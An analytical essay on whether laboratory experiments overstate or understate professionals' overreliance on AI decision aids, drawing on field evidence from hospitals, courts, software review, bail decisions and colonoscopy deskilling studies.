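Unsafe alerts could have misled officers in at most 42 of the 1,000 cases. In the Pakistani experiment, wrong advice in half of the cases led physicians to make about 180 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000. Even if officers in Nairobi were just as likely as those physicians to follow any single piece of wrong advice, the total damage would be much smaller.

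Red alerts cannot reveal omission errors, which would occur where the tool showed a green tick but should have shown a warning. One possible sign of such errors is that officers with the tool classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had identified some eligible patients as already diabetic. Officers may instead have stopped asking about risks that the tool did not raise. The gap could also be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons and did not correct for that. Testing these explanations would require reviewing a sample of green ticks.

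### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have provided the clearest examples of people accepting a language model's mistakes at work. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which lawyers submitted a brief containing six court decisions that a language model had made up.

An invented citation in these filings is good evidence that someone relied on the model and did not check, even without a comparison group, because a lawyer working from a law library is very unlikely to invent six cases. Overreliance is harder to establish from the medical records, since a radiologist who agrees with an AI's wrong answer might have reached the same answer alone. The other side's lawyers have a reason to look the cited cases up, and a search will usually show whether they exist.

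The lawyers did not check the citations, even though checking would have taken little effort. The effort of checking therefore can't be the whole explanation for overreliance on written advice. A citation with a plausible name, court and date may not look as if it needs checking.

Courts have since dealt with many more such filings, but their number doesn't show how often lawyers miss invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with a model or how often they removed an invented case before submitting. Suppose, with made-up figures, that courts have found 1,000 filings with fake cases. If lawyers drafted 10 million filings with a model that made up a case in 1% of them, they missed 1,000 of 100,000 affected drafts, an f of 1%. If they drafted 100,000 filings with a model that did so in 2% of them, they missed 1,000 of 2,000, an f of 50%.

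The count also leaves out subtler mistakes. A model may cite a real case but misstate what the judge decided, and the other side will discover that only by reading the decision. Courts are probably most likely to find invented cases.

Wider collections of incidents have the same gap. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that reports involving overreliance had risen as AI spread. But wider use would produce more incidents even if each user were as careful as before. Their definition of overreliance was also broader than following wrong advice, because it included any case in which people relied on an AI without adequate supervision.

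### Code that passes review

Software companies keep better records than courts. A programmer submits a change, a colleague reviews it, and the company merges it into the product or sends it back. If a merged change causes trouble, someone may revert, or undo, it. The share of changes merged and the share later reverted seem to offer a simple check on whether programmers accept bad code from a model. In July 2026, He and colleagues reportedly found that output among 802 developers had doubled while both shares stayed flat.

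Flat rates are compatible with more bad code. The figures below are invented.

| Each month | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 200 |
| Defective changes | 10 | 20 |
| Defects caught in review | 6 | 8 |
| Changes merged | 94 (94%) | 192 (96%) |
| Merged changes later reverted | 2 (2.1%) | 4 (2.1%) |
| Defects left in the product | 2 | 8 |

In this example, the model's code is no worse than the programmers' own, but reviewers have twice as much to read and catch a smaller share of the defects. The merge and revert rates barely change, while the number of defects left in the product quadruples.

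A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. Programmers often fix a faulty change with another change, which doesn't affect the revert rate. Revert rates are worst at detecting defects like security holes, which may go unnoticed until somebody exploits them. Ibrahim and colleagues use insecure code as their example of overreliance, in which a programmer accepts a model's suggestion despite having the expertise to reject it.

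Approval records are even weaker evidence of overreliance. Some coding tools, known as agents, run commands themselves and ask the user to approve each one, or let her turn the requests off. If one command in 500 is dangerous, a user who reads every request carefully will approve 99.8% of them, compared with 100% for a user who reads none. Turning the requests off does not prove carelessness either, since the user may inspect the finished work instead.

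A software company, unlike a hospital, can plant errors in real work. It could add a few changes with known defects to the review queue, label some as written by a model and others as written by a colleague, and block them all from reaching customers. The share that reviewers approve would show how often they miss defects, and the difference in approval rates between the two labels would show whether they check the model's work less carefully than a colleague's. To learn whether reviewers miss more defects as output grows, the company would have to repeat the test in quiet and busy weeks.

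## Which features of real settings explain the gaps?

Comparisons of laboratory and field results for other psychological effects show how large a gap to expect. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) drew 217 comparisons of an effect in a laboratory and in a more realistic setting from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Effects that were strong in the laboratory tended to be strong in the field. The correlation between laboratory and field effect sizes was 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

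Laboratory results predicted the ranking of the effects better than their size. The average effect was 0.17 in both settings, but the differences between paired laboratory and field effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, so a typical difference was about as large as a typical effect. In 30 pairs, about 14%, the field effect was in the opposite direction from the laboratory effect.

Laboratory and field effects matched much more closely in research on people at work than in social psychology. They correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53, and only two of 71 effects reversed direction in the field, compared with 21 of 80. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, still warns against assuming that any particular laboratory effect will hold at work. Research on decision aids arguably also belongs to human experimental psychology, where Mitchell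 had only five pairs of laboratory and field effects, which correlated at 0.61.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell explains the difference by saying that workplace researchers try to recreate the field in the laboratory, while social psychologists try to evoke the same thoughts with different materials. Experiments on decision aids use both approaches. A simulated cockpit resembles a pilot's job, but diagnosing an invented disease such as Lyndsay syndrome only loosely resembles a physician's.

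Small effects also reversed more often, in 22.7% of Mitchell's pairs compared with 2.6% for large effects. The 12 extra errors per 100 decisions in Goddard's pooled medical studies come to about 0.12 on Mitchell's scale, which is small. In Skitka's flights, students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events and students without it missed 3%, a difference of about 0.46 on the same scale.

These figures may overstate how well laboratory results predict field results. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found a similar correlation of 0.73 in social science, but caution that researchers choose the pairs to compare ad hoc. Mitchell also compared averages over many studies, and a single experiment is a weaker guide to field results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*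 (2026), a proposed standard for trials of AI, cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicate with the same pattern in new data.

### Rare errors and rare conditions

If an aid is wrong once in 200 cases, a participant who sees 40 cases has an 18% chance of seeing any errors, so experimenters plant errors far more often. But frequent errors give people a reason to check the advice, and recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made less effort when their AI was more accurate. If that pattern continues as errors get rarer, people using a very accurate aid at work will get wrong advice far less often than people using a poor one in a laboratory, but will be more likely to follow it when they do.

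The timing of errors also affects reliance. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical and led them to underrely on it later. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which probably made them more trusting than they would have been after seeing errors in their first week with a system at work.

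The prevalence of the condition affects flags and silence differently. Suppose an aid flags 90% of diseased cases and 10% of healthy ones.

| | Half of cases diseased | One case in 200 diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flagged case is diseased | 90% | 4% |
| Chance that an unflagged case is healthy | 90% | 99.9% |

Someone who learned these rates from experience would doubt the flags in the second column and trust the aid when it flagged nothing. Moving the same aid from a test set to a clinic should therefore reduce commission errors and increase omission errors. Hospital records loosely fit this pattern. Doctors in Seoul followed about 2% of irrelevant drug alerts, while two reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital failed for years without any user reporting it.

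Dratsch's and Taib's mammography experiments each used a single set of cases, so neither tests the prediction directly. A direct test would need sets of cases with different cancer prevalence, and some readers working without the aid on each set, because rarity alone makes people miss more cancers.

### Feedback on how cases turn out

Seeing how cases turn out should correct both overreliance and underreliance, but in experiments it often hasn't. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study lost confidence in a better forecaster after seeing it make mistakes, while physicians in the Lyndsay syndrome experiment saw every patient's outcome and kept following a useless label.

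At work, feedback is often one-sided. If a radiologist rejects a correct flag for a lung clot, the patient may come back seriously ill. If she accepts a false flag, the patient takes blood thinners and usually does well, and no one finds out that there was no clot. She will conclude from experience that rejecting flags is dangerous and accepting them is safe. This could explain some of the fall in rejected flags at the hospitals Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, even if the radiologists learned nothing about the software's accuracy.

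Bail judges also get one-sided feedback, but it can make them less likely to follow the algorithm. They hear about releases that go wrong but not about defendants they jailed needlessly, which may be why the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study became stricter with low-risk defendants after a release went wrong. In both jobs the feedback encourages caution, so people will seem to defer to the aid when it recommends caution and resist it when it recommends leniency.

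Experiments with planted errors either give no feedback or give it on every case, so they miss this effect. Researchers could test it by telling one group the outcome of every case and another group only the outcomes of patients they had cleared.

### Workload and long series of cases

Long experiments can tire participants, and tired people may stop checking the AI's predictions. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether long experiments cause the overreliance they measure. Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with a statistical model's prediction on the screen. Each block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track how reliance changed over the series.

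Participants who worked through all 50 biographies in one session agreed with about 47% of the wrong predictions in the first block and 60% in the last, according to a fitted trend. Their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

If fatigue caused the rise in overreliance, short sessions should have prevented it. The other participants did five biographies at a time, in sessions at least an hour apart, but did not rely on the model less overall, and in one analysis relied on it more. Some complained about the number of sessions, so the shorter format may not have been less tiring. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the long series or a general growth in trust raised overreliance. Nobody worked without predictions, so some of the agreement came from people who would have made the same mistake alone.

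Other evidence on workload is no clearer, with no detectable effect on Lyell's students and opposite effects in Zara's two groups of countries.

How much a long experiment misleads probably depends on the job. Fifty quick decisions in a row are a fair model of screening, because a radiologist reads one scan after another, much as Zhang's participants read biographies. They are a poor model of a child-protection hotline, where a worker deals with a call and looks up the family's records.

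### Advice before or after one's own judgement

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice gave radiologists little protection against overreliance in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment. If it did protect people, experiments that use the two-answer method would understate overreliance.

Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, found a small difference in the other direction. Ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from images using two versions of an AI tool, one that showed all the information at once and one that revealed it in stages to encourage reflection. The specialists moved slightly further towards the AI's advice with the staged version, where the weight of advice was 0.14 compared with 0.10. One of them said the staged version seemed to have "a machine that thinks". With ten people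 the difference could easily be chance, but a delay meant to make users think may also make the software seem more thoughtful.

### Knowledge that the aid lacks

The specialists in Turchi and colleagues' study saw only images. "We don't actually work this way," one senior clinician told the researchers, and mentioned braces, smoking and age as factors to consider before deciding what a lesion might be.

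Such knowledge protects people because it gives them evidence unaffected by the aid's mistakes. Suppose a worker on a child-protection hotline puts the odds that a family is in danger at even, and a faulty score lowers them to 1 to 4. If she knows nothing else, she closes the case. If the call and the family's records then raise the odds tenfold, to 2.5 to 1, she sends an investigator. Staff in Allegheny County had such information when the software fault lowered some families' scores, and they investigated many of those families anyway.

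Agarwal and colleagues experimentally varied whether radiologists had the patient's clinical history. The history helped them, but the AI's predictions, on average, did not. Laboratory studies that leave out such information will probably overstate how often people follow wrong advice at work.

The same freedom lets people override good advice for bad reasons, as some hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study seem to have done. Extra information helps only if it predicts the outcome and the person gives it the right weight.

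### Choosing when to use the aid

Experimenters usually give participants advice on every case, but staff who have a choice may ask for it only sometimes. In Turchi and colleagues' study, specialists said they would use an AI mainly for complex or ambiguous cases.

Under the formulas for correct answers gained and lost, the effect of an aid depends on which cases people consult it for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinician has 800 easy cases, of which she gets 95% right alone, and 200 hard ones, of which she gets half right. The aid is wrong on 5% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. When she is right and the aid is wrong, she switches to its answer 60% of the time. When she is wrong and the aid is right, she switches half the time. If she consults the aid only on the hard cases, she gains 40 correct answers and loses 12. If she also consults it on the easy ones, she gains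 another 19 but loses about 23 more. An experiment that displays advice on every case includes those 23 losses. A workplace where people ask for help may avoid most of them, if they can tell which cases are hard.

When employees can choose whether to use an aid, those who trust it are probably more likely to open it, so they may follow its errors more readily than the average employee would. Among the physicians in Pakistan, the estimated effect of wrong advice was larger when the analysis excluded those who never consulted the model. An employer who pilots an aid with volunteers and then makes it compulsory should expect employees to follow its errors at a different rate than the volunteers did.

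### Blame for disagreeing

Participants in most experiments can't be sued for their decisions, but radiologists can. A 2026 study by Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State, and colleagues examined how jurors might judge a radiologist who rejects an AI's finding, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, describes the case that 282 people read. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a brain scan to check for bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

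Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it twice, first without the AI and then with it. In the first group, 106 of 142 (nearly 75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. The gap is about 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 33.

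This can give a radiologist a reason to agree with the AI even when she doubts it. Suppose she thinks each of 100 flags has a 5% chance of being right. If she dismisses them all, she expects to miss five bleeds, and the jury in each lawsuit will learn that the AI was correct. If she accepts them all, about 95 patients get a wrong finding, and some may lose a treatment they needed. But a patient harmed by a wrong finding may never learn of the mistake, and the radiologist can say the software agreed with her. Two of the readers in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment admitted to this pressure, and Albright's explanation of the judges' behaviour in Kentucky is similar.

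The jury study tested only part of this argument. Every participant read about a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI, so the results do not show whether jurors would forgive one who agreed with a wrong AI. The study also had no version without AI, so it cannot separate blame for ignoring the software from blame for missing the bleed. Participants judged a short written case, without hearing arguments from lawyers or experts. AJMC (2026) notes that researchers do not yet know whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality.

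At work, a radiologist who records her own opinion before seeing the AI's has less to fear legally from keeping it. Reading first may therefore help in a way that Pesapane and colleagues' experiment could not detect, since their radiologists faced no lawsuits.

### Months of use

Most experiments end within hours, while employees may use an aid for years. In Wang and Baiocchi's models, people may over time defer more and more, tune out the aid's alerts, or learn when it is right. Only the first change would make a short experiment understate overreliance. In the Dane County trial of risk scores, researchers found no sign that seeing the score in earlier cases affected the judge's later decisions, but they acknowledge that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

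Long use may also change how well people work without the aid. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that began using an AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. As part of a trial, the centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 endoscopists performed without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

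No endoscopists went without the AI throughout the study, so anything else that changed that winter could also help explain the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the patients probably remain, and notes that the researchers did not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel.

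That gap matters because the endoscopists seem to have been busier after the AI was introduced, and endoscopists who hurry may find fewer growths without having lost any skill. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the AI and 1,382 from afterwards, with and without AI. The second figure excludes the first 100 at each centre.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it.

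| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided performance after exposure | On days without AI, while AI was in use on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Success rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Success rate without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |

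Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and fade once people stop using the AI. The two studies may also have looked at different growths. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change in Poland, so the endoscopists there may mostly have missed small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The inexperienced ones raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. They showed no clear gain or loss afterwards, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that last phase.

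Using an aid early in training may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with the software did better in later colonoscopies, though they studied only six endoscopists.

If unaided performance does fall, trials that switch an aid on and off will overstate its benefit. Suppose endoscopists find growths in 28% of patients before an AI arrives, and afterwards in 30% with it and 22% without it. Comparing days with and without AI shows an eight-point gain, but the detection rate on AI days is only two points higher than before the AI arrived, and the rate on other days is six points lower.

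### Three readings of the evidence

One possible explanation is that laboratory experiments overstate overreliance because they combine many conditions that make people follow bad advice. Participants are often novices who have never used the aid, cannot consult a colleague and know little beyond what is on the screen. Researchers choose which errors the aid makes, sometimes vouch for it and attach no real consequences to participants' mistakes. Professionals with their own information behave differently. Hospital doctors followed bad drug alerts far less often than medical students did, hotline workers resisted scores that were far too low, and companies complain mainly that staff reject good recommendations. Turchi and colleagues, drawing on Zhang's experiment, argue that judging isolated cases in rapid succession may produce overreliance that would not occur in clinical work.

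The field evidence comes mostly from people who had strong reasons to resist the aids, which weakens this reading. Most of the audited alerts in Seoul were irrelevant, and the Allegheny staff had heard the call. This evidence doesn't show how professionals respond to a wrong suggestion from an accurate aid that they have used for a year and cannot easily check.

Laboratories may instead understate overreliance. Participants know they are being studied, and they meet an error every few minutes. An employee may go months without noticing one, and she may have good reason to think that disagreeing with the aid will cause her more trouble than agreeing. Workplace records also miss errors that staff accept, so on this view the many bad overrides they contain are weak evidence of how often staff accept bad advice. The accepted errors that are discovered can be serious, as with the silent lead-test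 reminder and the invented court cases.

Supporters of this reading can explain why the evidence is missing, but they still need that evidence. Some field evidence also counts against their reading. MASAI, the randomised screening trial, makes a large net rise in missed cancers unlikely, and the Norwegian endoscopists kept their skills. Neither result rules out a high rate of following wrong advice, but each limits how much harm this could have done in that setting.

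The third reading is that experiments identify a mechanism but cannot establish how large its effect is. By planting errors, researchers can show, even under unrealistic conditions, that wrong advice can turn some professionals' right answers into wrong ones. But the size of the effect varies too much between laboratories to give one rate that workplaces could match. Wrong advice spoiled about a fifth of otherwise right answers in Goddard's pooled studies, at most about 40% among the physicians in Pakistan, and about 45% for the cancers that the AI missed in Taib's mammography experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* reaches a similar conclusion about medicine, where the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

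This reading is testable only if it predicts where overreliance will be more common, and the differences between laboratories and workplaces supply such predictions. Where the condition is rare, staff should follow fewer of the aid's false flags than participants in experiments do, and miss more of the cases it fails to flag. Where staff find out about only one kind of mistake, or only one kind leads to lawsuits, they should drift towards the decision that avoids it, whether or not the aid recommends it.

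The third reading fits the evidence best, but the evidence also gives some indication of the size. Laboratory studies probably overstate how often professionals obey wrong warnings from aids that raise many false alarms, and the hospital records support this fairly well. The studies may understate how much people miss when they use accurate aids that are usually silent, but the support for that is much thinner. It consists mainly of two cases in which reminders broke and nobody counted the missed tests, and a fall in adenoma detection that a busier winter might explain.
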